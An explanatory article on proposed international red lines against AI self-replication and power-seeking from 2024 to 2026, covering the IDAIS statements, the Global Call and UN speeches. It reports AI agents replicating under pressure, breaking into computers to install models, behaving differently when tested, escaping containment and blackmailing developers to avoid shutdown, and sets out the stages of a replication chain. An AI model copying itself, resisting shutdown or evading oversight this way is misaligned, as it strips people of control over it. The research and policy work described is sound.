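# International red lines on autonomous replication and power-seeking by AI, and how far they restrict AI agents

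## AI services, AI agents and the meaning of a red line

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. Since 2024 scientists and civil-society groups have urged governments to agree on a short list of such limits. Two of them are that an AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval and should not gather undue power. These two concern the conduct of AI systems more than that of their users. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign run by two civil-society organisations, began during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 and asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

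Both limits stem from a worry about loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a scenario in which AI systems end up running outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. How well the limits would prevent this depends on what kind of AI systems people build and run.

### Models, agents and services

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Some developers keep their weights private, while others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A model does little on its own, so developers combine it with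 other software, such as a chat window, a content filter or a link to a web browser, to make an AI system.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions with little human direction. It may create files, buy things on the web or hand part of the work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect the systems they connect to. Autonomy comes in degrees. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, includes only systems that can make consequential decisions without constant input from the user. It draws on a scale that grades autonomy by the user's role, from operating the system, through collaborating with it and approving its decisions, to observing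 it.

An AI service is simpler than an AI agent, and it performs a bounded task on request and then stops. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the word "service" its meaning in this debate. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls services "tasks performed to serve a client".

Booking travel shows the difference between a bounded service and an open-ended agent. Suppose a woman in Lisbon has to be in Berlin on 12 May. With a bounded service, she enters the date and a limit of 200 euros. The system shows her four flights, buys the one she picks and stops, without keeping her card number. With an open-ended agent, she hands over her card, her email password and a standing instruction to manage her travel as cheaply as possible. The agent watches fares for months, cancels and rebooks, negotiates with hotels by email, opens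 loyalty accounts in her name, and perhaps rents a small server so that it can keep watching fares when her laptop is off. She did not request any of these steps individually, but each serves the goal she set. By the end, the agent has more accounts and computing power than she gave it, and it no longer depends on her laptop.

The same model could act as an AI service or an AI agent. The difference is how long it runs, what it can access and who chooses the next step. Many systems fall in between. For example, an agent might spend twenty minutes on airline websites, book one whole trip and shut down. It chooses its own actions, but its task has an end. Drexler would count that as a service, because he treats agents as one class of product that provides services. The main contrast is with a general agent, which can pursue open-ended goals across most domains.

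### Drexler's proposal

Drexler argued that AI progress could become very fast without any one system rewriting itself. He was responding to a picture in which very capable AI is a single mind-like agent that improves itself until people can no longer keep up. He pointed out that AI technology advances through research and development, which breaks down into separate tasks such as devising training algorithms, building tests and designing chips. None of these needs a system that is competent at everything, and if AI can take over human tasks in general, it can take over these as well. One of the available services would be developing new services, so together the services could meet almost any demand. He called this "comprehensive AI services". In slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he remarked that "comprehensive" plays the same role as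 "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

Drexler's favourite example is translation. The system receives a text, translates it, and the episode ends. It might know more psychology, chemistry and engineering than any human and use all of that knowledge to translate better, but nothing in the job rewards it for keeping itself running or collecting resources. Drexler argues that the same holds for bounded tasks generally, however intelligent the system. He meant his model of AI services partly as a description of how companies already developed AI and partly as advice to keep doing so. He did not propose a ban on general agents, and he warned that a rich supply of AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

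He did think that few people would have much reason to build them, because services would offer the same value at less risk. He called the incentive to develop risky self-transforming agents "remarkably small". This is the most doubtful step in his argument. Casper and colleagues report that releases of AI agents accelerated sharply in 2025 and that the agents became more autonomous. Many of those agents do bounded work and fit his scheme well enough. But if customers want systems that run for longer with less and less supervision, rules would be needed as well as the market to produce a services-only world, in which people use advanced AI as many bounded services and nobody runs uncontrolled general agents.

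### Prohibitions, thresholds, promises and laws

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea of a red line to humanitarian law and arms control, where the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition rather than careful management. The organisers of the Global Call apply this idea to AI, where their red lines are prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

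People also use "red line" for something weaker, a threshold, which is a measured level of capability at which agreed safeguards, or a halt, become due. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic used "red line" for abilities that would be too risky under the safeguards it then had, and it promised to prepare stricter safeguards for models with those abilities. A model that reached Anthropic's line could therefore go ahead once the stricter safeguards were in place. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats red lines as points that trigger a large response from developers or governments, and Casper and colleagues write of thresholds that "serve as early warnings or red lines". The difference matters because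 a developer who reaches a threshold may continue with the agreed safeguards, while one who reaches a red line in the strict sense must stop.

A limit on AI can be voluntary or set by law, whether it is a prohibition or a threshold. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may damage its reputation, but the breach itself brings no legal penalty. A law gives a state the power to punish violations. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", a condition that leaves the promise well short of a ban. In the same year, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that AI should never decide on the use of nuclear weapons. That limit is absolute, but it rests on a political understanding.

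The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including social scoring of citizens. California's Senate Bill 53 instead requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, and to publish their plans for reducing them. Jackson and colleagues describe both laws as a move toward enforceable red lines. The term fits the California law less well, because a duty to assess risks and publish plans does not prohibit anything.

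### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Limits also differ in what they apply to. *AI red lines* (World Economic Forum, March 2025), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight co-authors, mainly distinguishes limits on human uses of AI from limits on AI behaviour. The AI Act's limits on video surveillance restrict human uses. Limits on behaviour cover actions that a system must not take whether or not a person asked for them. The paper's example is an agent that must not watch people through webcams, even if doing so would make it easier to fulfil a legitimate request.

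The same subject can call for both a limit on use and a limit on behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (September 2025), a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses surveillance of public places as its example. A limit on use forbids people to deploy a system to monitor a street, even if the system is capable of it. A limit on behaviour requires the developer to build the system so that it will not track the neighbours even when its owner tells it to. The traveller from Lisbon would break a limit on use if she set her agent to follow a former partner's hotel bookings, while the agent would break a limit on behaviour if it hacked a hotel's reservation system to get her the cheap room she wanted.

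According to the World Economic Forum publication, enforcement would probably differ between uses and behaviours. For uses, as for most human conduct, the state typically punishes violations afterwards. For behaviours, it can also set conditions before anyone deploys the system, such as design requirements, a licence, or a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given purpose. Unapproved replication and power-seeking are behaviours, since a system might do either without any human wanting it. Prior conditions matter for both because a fine imposed after people have lost control of a system does not restore that control.

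Campaigners also tend to blur the difference between what a system can do (its capability) and what it tends to do when it can (its propensity). The Global Call explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", and its sample line on replication would prohibit building systems *capable* of copying themselves without human authorisation. Under the World Economic Forum version, AI systems must not make such copies. A system that could copy itself to another computer without authorisation but never has would break the Global Call's line but not the World Economic Forum's. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) avoids this confusion by listing "use cases, behaviors or capabilities" separately.

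Limits on capability and limits on use both have drawbacks. A tester can check for a capability before release by setting the system the task and watching whether it succeeds, whereas, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, authorities can enforce a limit on use only after somebody has misbehaved or suffered harm. That is a strong argument for capability limits, but dangerous abilities are often ordinary ones put to a bad purpose. An agent that can rent a server, move files and start a program is useful to any systems administrator, and it already has much of what it needs to copy itself. A strict capability limit would therefore rule out a lot of helpful software.

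A limit on conduct exempts that software, but it requires someone to predict how the system will act in untested situations. Casper and colleagues note that some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so good conduct in the laboratory is weaker evidence than it looks. A limit on conduct is weaker still for models with open weights, because a user can retrain the model to remove its restraint.

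### What makes a line workable

The World Economic Forum article lists three properties that a behavioural red line should ideally have. Clarity means that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation does severe harm and clearly breaks social norms. Universality means that the line applies across contexts, countries and periods. The article adds that compliance should take real engineering, so that a developer cannot satisfy the rule with a simple output filter.

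They then test nine candidate lines without endorsing any, and several do badly. A ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define clearly, because whether advice is effective depends on who is asking and what that person already knows. Defamation law varies by country, as do the groups that discrimination law protects. Even the line against physical attacks on humans has a possible exception for authorised military use, which is hard to reconcile with a limit meant to hold universally.

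Self-replication is on their list and passes the test fairly well. Power-seeking is not on the list, and the OECD post helps to explain why. Self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes, but it is hard to say where power-seeking begins, and whether it includes giving a persuasive answer or requesting more computing power for a harmless goal. The post tentatively suggests forbidding any action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. Read literally, that could catch the travel agent when it rents its server, and perhaps when it learns a better way to search for fares. The post's more promising suggestion is that regulators define what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrow the grey area between them case by case.

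Precise red lines also have a drawback. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it moves from the abstract danger that prompted it. Another, a former researcher at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it will miss whatever its drafters failed to describe.

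The red lines published by the World Economic Forum are "not intended to be exhaustive". They cover particular acts and abilities, whereas Drexler distinguishes systems that do a bounded job and stop from systems that carry on toward an open-ended goal. A system of the second kind could avoid all the listed acts. For example, an agent might manage a company's affairs for years without copying itself, breaking into a computer or using an account its owner had not given it, while the people responsible for it gradually stopped checking what it did. Even if governments agreed on every red line now under discussion and every developer kept to them, there might still be uncontrolled general agents.

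## The calls for red lines from 2024 to 2026 and what their texts say

Most current proposals for AI red lines go back to a list that Chinese and Western scientists wrote in Beijing in March 2024. They met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small conferences that each end in a joint statement. Four computer scientists started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

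### Five lines from Beijing

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. The first rules out any AI system that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability that it creates. Under the second, no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The third rules out AI that gives people substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, and the fourth rules out AI that can, by itself, carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm. The fifth rules out systems that can keep misleading their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines, or how likely they are to do so.

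The replication line restricts a system's abilities, while the power-seeking line restricts its actions. The replication line also sets two conditions, approval and assistance. If an engineer approves an agent's request to copy itself to a second server but does not help, an agent that can finish the copy alone still crosses the line as written. Later drafters dropped the word "assistance". The deception line protects the rest of the list, because a test for replication is unreliable if the system can hide the ability from the tester. The scientists did not explain "unduly", and they described the whole list as non-exhaustive.

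The scientists asked governments to start by registering AI models and training runs above a certain size or level of capability, so that each state would know about the most advanced AI within its borders and could stop its distribution. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a line. The scientists set no date for this, but asked that the tests be ready before there was a meaningful risk of a breach.

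Besides the founders, the roughly two dozen signatories included Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who works on AI governance. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also signed. The list shows unusual agreement between scientists in rival countries. But nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed, so it is weak evidence of what the leading American developers would have accepted in 2024.

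The day after the drafting, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the press release *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The release is the hosts' own account of a private meeting, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit China to anything.

The group returned to the Beijing lines at its next two meetings. In Venice in September 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers should have to prove to their national authorities that their systems would not cross the lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists concentrated on deception and wrote that some existing systems had both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around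 the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes a call for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. The scientists left it to the international community to establish those lines. This time one signatory, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, worked at a leading American developer.

By 2026 the group had shifted its focus to misuse. At its London meeting the scientists warned that, within a year, people with little technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities of a state, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions loss of control only as one of the broader challenges ahead.

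### The Global Call

The Global Call for AI Red Lines brought the idea to a much wider public. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the United Nations' 80th anniversary meeting. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), lists more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By about the middle of 2026, the call's website listed more than 300 people and over 90 organisations.

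Several senior people at AI companies signed in their own names, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, who runs information security at Anthropic. Their employers did not sign. One prominent developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), signed as an organisation, and its chief executive had already signed the Beijing list. No government signed.

The call is a few paragraphs long and contains no list of red lines. The signatories describe dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They want those lines to build on existing international frameworks and the promises companies have already made.

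The examples are in a set of questions and answers on the campaign's website, where the organisers warn that they do not endorse any particular line and that the answers may not match every signatory's views. Six concern human uses of AI. They would keep AI from making nuclear launch decisions, stop machines from killing people without meaningful human control, and prohibit mass surveillance, undisclosed impersonation of humans, the sexual exploitation and manipulation of children, and mass persuasion by systems more persuasive than any human expert. Four concern AI behaviour and cover uncontrolled release of hacking agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, unapproved replication, and systems that people cannot switch off immediately after losing control of them.

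The replication example cites the Beijing scientists but is looser than their line. It requires only human "authorization", while the Beijing line also requires human assistance, and it counts self-improvement only if it is significant. An agent that rewrites its own instructions after a failed task would arguably cross the Beijing line but not this one, because the improvement is small.

The examples no longer include power-seeking or deception of designers and regulators. The organisers do not explain why. One likely reason for dropping power-seeking is that it is hard to define, a problem the campaign's supporters had discussed on the OECD's website. The closest substitute is the rule about switching systems off, which the organisers take from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil-society text of 2018. That rule is useful, but a system could gather a great deal of money and influence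 while its off switch still worked.

The next steps that the organisers suggest would also leave the binding part until after the deadline. They describe two possible results by the end of 2026. Either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a joint statement to launch talks on a treaty. The organisers justify the urgency partly with a forecast that Google DeepMind reported in 2024, in which experts thought AI might be able to replicate and spread across the internet on its own as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

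When the statement came out, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* called it a meaningful step but predicted that turning it into action would be difficult.

### The experts in London

The organisers then held workshops in several countries to find out which red lines people could agree on. They report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, came up at every workshop, and they take this as a sign of convergence. This is weak evidence, because the organisers chose whom to invite and participants had the campaign's examples to start from.

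The fullest record comes from a closed session in London on 4 December 2025, part of the annual Athens Roundtable conference. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries took part, including people from national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. The Future Society stresses that the red lines in its report had notable support but not full consensus.

The participants discussed rules on loss of control that are more concrete than the Beijing list or the Global Call's examples. The rules would forbid any AI system to update its own weights in real time, deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, and keep those models away from large financial and cloud-computing services. They would also ban AI systems from using steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text, to coordinate in secret.

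The participants listed self-replication as a danger but proposed no separate rule against it, only this limit on access. A model that cannot reach a cloud provider or a bank account will find it hard to set up copies of itself or accumulate resources, and an inspector can check access permissions far more easily than motives. But the rule is also much broader. The travel agent that rented a small server for its owner in Lisbon might have to ask her first, and the rule could affect companies that already use AI agents to manage large cloud systems. The participants doubted the rule would work, since a capable system might find a back door or persuade a human to obtain the resources for it.

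They were doubtful about the self-improvement line too. Some pointed out that companies already use AI to train and improve AI, so any cut-off would be arbitrary and open to dispute. They broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty, and thought it more realistic to write red lines into public procurement, financing agreements and industry rules, and to draft model laws that countries could adapt. This is in tension with the Global Call, whose organisers include the same Future Society and which asks for an international agreement within about a year.

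*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 returned to a simple prohibition. A far broader coalition than the scientists' endorsed it, including trade unions, church groups and family-policy organisations. Its text, on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' petition page *Say No To Reckless AI*, includes a clause against designing AI that can copy or improve itself, prevent people from switching it off, or command weapons of mass destruction. The clause covers only what developers design, so it leaves out abilities that a system might pick up in training without anyone intending it.

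### What UN officials mean by red lines

In July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres made red lines the second of his four priorities (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). His red lines concerned human rights. He said that in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide", and that humans must answer for the result. He also called for a legal ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control. These are limits on how people use AI, and an AI system could copy itself to other servers without crossing any of them.

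Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came much closer to the worry about loss of control. In *HRC 63*, his opening speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September (Türk 2026), he told governments that an AI is "too powerful" if it breaks out of its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. He wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those that supply them, to "come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification. He also promised to write to the companies to urge them to reduce the risks within their control.

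Türk gave no list either, and his examples describe a dangerous system more than they define a forbidden act. He also lacks the power to make anyone comply. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes that the Council cannot bind states, and that no agreement of the kind the Global Call wanted existed four months before its deadline. It adds that the European Union's existing bans all concern how people use AI, and that none limits a system's capabilities.

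### September 2026

During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, two of the people and groups behind the earlier texts made new demands, both of which put less emphasis on a list of forbidden acts.

Bengio had signed the Beijing list, the Shanghai statement and the Global Call. On 23 September he addressed the Security Council, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of containment and launched cyberattacks against their instructions. He argued that nobody, whether a company or a country, should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, though *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* does not contain the words "red lines". Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. They would also need a licence, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and would have to report every security incident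 and carry liability insurance.

Under the Beijing list, an inspector checks whether a system can copy itself or has gained undue power. Bengio's licensing scheme would instead require the developer to make the case that the system as a whole is safe before building it. This would catch dangers that nobody had thought to list, but it depends heavily on what counts as proof, and Bengio told the Council that the companies have no convincing technical solutions to the risks they admit.

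The next day CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, a group that holds events alongside UN meetings, published their own statement. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) mainly calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". In RSI, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The statement argues that institutions already struggle to keep pace with AI, and that AI that improves itself would widen the gap. Companies have set their own limits, but at present they also measure them and judge whether they have kept them. The statement says governments should use those limits as the starting point for one common threshold, which somebody independent should verify. It adds that Türk had already asked companies to limit RSI.

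They then list what governments need to put in place. An independent authority should enforce the rules and make developers show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only internally. Covering internal systems is important for RSI because a model that helps to build its successor may never go on sale. Auditors should decide for themselves what to test and be free to publish what they find. Companies should report serious incidents quickly, and governments should be able to respond together, if necessary by shutting systems down. The drafters also want more countries to join the 27 or more heads of state and government who had signed a call for human control of frontier AI that week, and want all of them to start negotiating international thresholds now.

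By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, compared with hundreds for the Global Call. The text is more specific than the Global Call but sets a weaker kind of limit. It applies only "until it can be done safely", a condition that a developer might one day meet, so it is a threshold and not a red line in the strict sense. The text doesn't address power-seeking, and it covers replication only if a copy that improves on the original would fall under RSI.

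Other campaigners also focused on recursive self-improvement. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, responded to the leaders' statement in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) by calling on AI companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately. In November the institute criticised a single developer in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The same month OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the French president's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA said the call lacked teeth.

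The table compares the main texts on the points that matter most for AI agents.

| Text | Replication | Self-improvement | Power-seeking | Deadline | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | No ability to copy itself without human approval and assistance | Same line | No actions that "unduly" increase power and influence | None | National regulators, with an international audit |
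| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Left open | Left open | Left open | None | An international body for standards and verification |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Example only: no ability to replicate without authorisation | Example only: no significant self-improvement without authorisation | Not among the examples | End of 2026 | National regulators and an independent international body |
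| The Future Society, London session, December 2025 | No separate line; limits on access to hardware and cloud services | No real-time updating of a model's own weights | Limits on access to money and computing power | None | National regulators and licensed independent certifiers |
| Bengio, Security Council, September 2026 | No separate line | No separate line | No separate line | None; "act now" | Licensing, with proof of safety to independent experts |
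| AI Safety Connect and partners, September 2026 | No separate line | Limit at a common threshold until it is safe | No separate line | Negotiations to open now | An independent authority that can verify thresholds |

### Whether the calls are too vague

The obvious complaint about the Global Call is that its signatories want red lines but will not commit themselves to any. A government could endorse the idea and then choose whichever red lines suit it. This can easily happen even in good faith. Guterres supported red lines in his speech, for example, but none of those he listed would stop an AI system from replicating.

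The organisers answer that the definitions have to come out of "scientific-diplomatic dialogues", because the states that will be bound by the lines need to shape them, and experts in each field know things that general campaigners do not. They point to the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, which in March 2026 reported on possible misuses of AI in its field. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, written by supporters of red lines, divides the work in the same way. It says that policymakers, regulators and experts should draw each line, and that developers must then prove that their systems do not cross it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, told The Verge (*A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*) that nations should first agree on what AI must never do.

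There is probably also a tactical reason. The signatories include PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and the chief scientist of OpenAI, which builds it. If the list had been strict enough for PauseAI, the chief scientist might not have signed.

This is a good argument for leaving the details open, since signatories of a public letter cannot settle how many copies on how many machines should count as replication, or what a valid test looks like. It is a weaker argument for leaving open which subjects the lines should cover. The Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing agreed on five, and officials still welcomed the result. An agreed list of subjects would also have let the campaign tell whether governments had met its deadline, because without one almost any declaration containing the words "red lines" could count as success.

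Greater precision might not have brought an agreement, though. By the September 2026 General Assembly, governments had had the Beijing list for two and a half years, and campaigners were still asking them to open negotiations. On 24 November, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported an appeal whose timetable runs well into 2027.

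Some groups now want a halt instead of red lines. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium would need a definition of "frontier", though not of undue power or unapproved copying. It would also require far more of the companies and governments that have not yet agreed to red lines.

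## Autonomous replication: what the line forbids and whether AI systems can cross it

As of late 2026, an AI system told to copy itself to another computer can often do so, at least when that computer is poorly protected. Several research groups have shown this in laboratory tests. The Beijing red line rules out systems "able to copy or improve" themselves unless a human explicitly approves and assists, and whether the tests cross it depends on how one reads that clause.

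### What the clause covers

Because the clause limits an ability, one successful test can show that a system has crossed the line. Under a ban on the act itself, like the one the World Economic Forum article lists, someone would have to catch a system copying itself.

But whether an AI system can copy itself depends on which computers it can reach and how well they are defended. Almost any coding agent, for example, can copy files to a computer that has been left unsecured. IDAIS did not say what kind of computer or what defences a test should assume, so testers have to choose, and their choice largely decides the result.

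The clause also doesn't specify whose approval counts. Suppose a criminal releases an AI program that breaks into computers and installs itself on each one. The criminal has explicitly approved the copying, but the program still crosses the line because the clause also requires assistance, and the program spreads without further help. The Global Call's sample line requires only authorisation, so it would not cover this program unless the word means permission from somebody entitled to give it, such as the owners of the computers.

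The clause also covers new systems of similar or greater ability, so a trivial change, such as compressing the weights to fit a smaller machine, does not evade it. But the clause leaves out weaker systems. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a computer and installed an AI model there. Opus 4.6 has no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5, a weaker model with open weights. A strict reader could say that no replication took place, although a working AI system had spread to a new computer.

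### Hard cases

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, uses a narrower definition, under which an agent replicates itself when it sets up a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights, the application code and the software they need to run. This settles some everyday cases that the Beijing clause leaves unclear.

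Many agents split up a long job by starting sub-agents, which are further sessions of the same model with their own instructions. A programming agent might start five without asking anyone, one for each part of a website. Under the narrower definition this is not replication, although in ordinary speech the agent has made five copies of itself. The weights have not moved. The developer's servers are running the same model for five more conversations, and closing the customer's account ends them all. A rule against starting sub-agents would forbid a great deal of ordinary software for little gain in safety.

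The more important question is whether the people who can stop the original agent can also stop its copies. Sub-agents become dangerous if they keep running after the job ends or run without anyone monitoring them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has studied whether agents could start such "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses the study. An agent inside an AI company would not have to steal its weights, because they are already on the company's computers.

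Cloud software can copy an AI system without a person approving each copy. If a shop's chatbot gets ten times its usual traffic before Christmas, for example, the shop's cloud software starts complete copies of it on more machines and removes them in January. The chatbot has not copied itself, because the copying follows a simple rule that an engineer wrote.

Explicit approval is harder to judge when an AI agent runs the servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests agents that distribute requests across servers running AI models. In a newer version of the test, an automatic process keeps shutting services down to free up machines, which gives the agent a reason to set up replicas elsewhere. According to Air and colleagues, another group found in 2025 that more than half of the models it tested tried to replicate under similar operational pressure. An operator who tells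 an agent to "keep the service running" approves a goal but leaves the agent to decide whether to make copies. An instruction to run up to twenty copies, on named machines, until 31 December would come much closer to explicit approval.

A user can also order a copy. Suppose the woman in Lisbon buys a new laptop and tells her travel agent to install itself there. She has approved the copy and helps by typing in her password, so the copy is legitimate. But an agent that can install itself for her can probably also do it without her, and the clause forbids that ability. If she tells it to "always keep a spare copy somewhere safe", she has approved any number of copies in places she has not chosen.

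People do most of the copying of open-weight models, and a person who downloads a model does not break a rule against systems copying themselves. Publication still removes an obstacle to self-replication, because an agent that runs on published weights can download them again. Air and colleagues saw some agents do this without any suggestion from the researchers. The developer cannot take published weights back, so a limit on capability would have to apply before publication.

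### Why strong parts can make a weak whole

To run beyond human control, an AI system would have to obtain its weights, obtain computing power, start a working copy, and keep that copy running while people tried to shut it down. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers roughly these four steps.

Each stage depends on the one before, so the chances of success multiply. Suppose a system succeeds at obtaining its weights 90% of the time. Once it has them, it finds computing power 80% of the time, then starts a working copy 50% of the time and keeps it running 30% of the time. These are invented figures. The chance of completing the whole chain is

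0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.108,

or about 11%. A tester who averaged the four scores would report 62.5%, which gives a very different impression.

Retries narrow the gap. If the system can try to start the copy five times without penalty, its chance of passing that stage rises from 50% to about 97%, and its chance of completing the chain rises to about 21%. Retries help much less with staying hidden, because a copy seldom gets another chance once its hosts discover it.

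In 47 runs by Air and colleagues, a version of Qwen3.5 had to complete nine steps to produce a replica that answered questions. The agents completed eight of the steps at least 75% of the time each, and the other step half the time. Only nine runs (19%) ended with a working replica.

Even a system that reliably makes working copies might not produce a growing population. Every copy stops eventually, because somebody deletes it, the hardware fails or the money runs out. The population grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor that lasts long enough to do the same. With the invented 11% success rate, a copy that makes five attempts in its lifetime produces 0.54 successors on average. A thousand such copies would shrink to about two after ten generations. If each copy made twenty attempts, it would produce 2.16 successors on average, and a single copy would become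 more than 2,000 after ten generations.

The same arithmetic applies to infectious disease. Defenders do not have to prevent every copy, as long as they find copies fast enough that each one makes fewer than one new copy on average.

### Results from 2026

The newest research concerns small models on cheap devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on Anthropic's website in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models with at most 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from Z.ai, completed the whole process in their simplified tests. The researchers expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

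In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that the researchers first ran a small model, slowly, by dividing it among 15 television boxes costing about 55 dollars each. They then built a network of eight simulated devices, placed an agent on one of them and told it to spread. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. When small models left notes for their successors, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

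The researchers expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. But no single company could switch off the self-copying AI models, because they would not need a data centre. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the researchers' advice to make devices harder to infect and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

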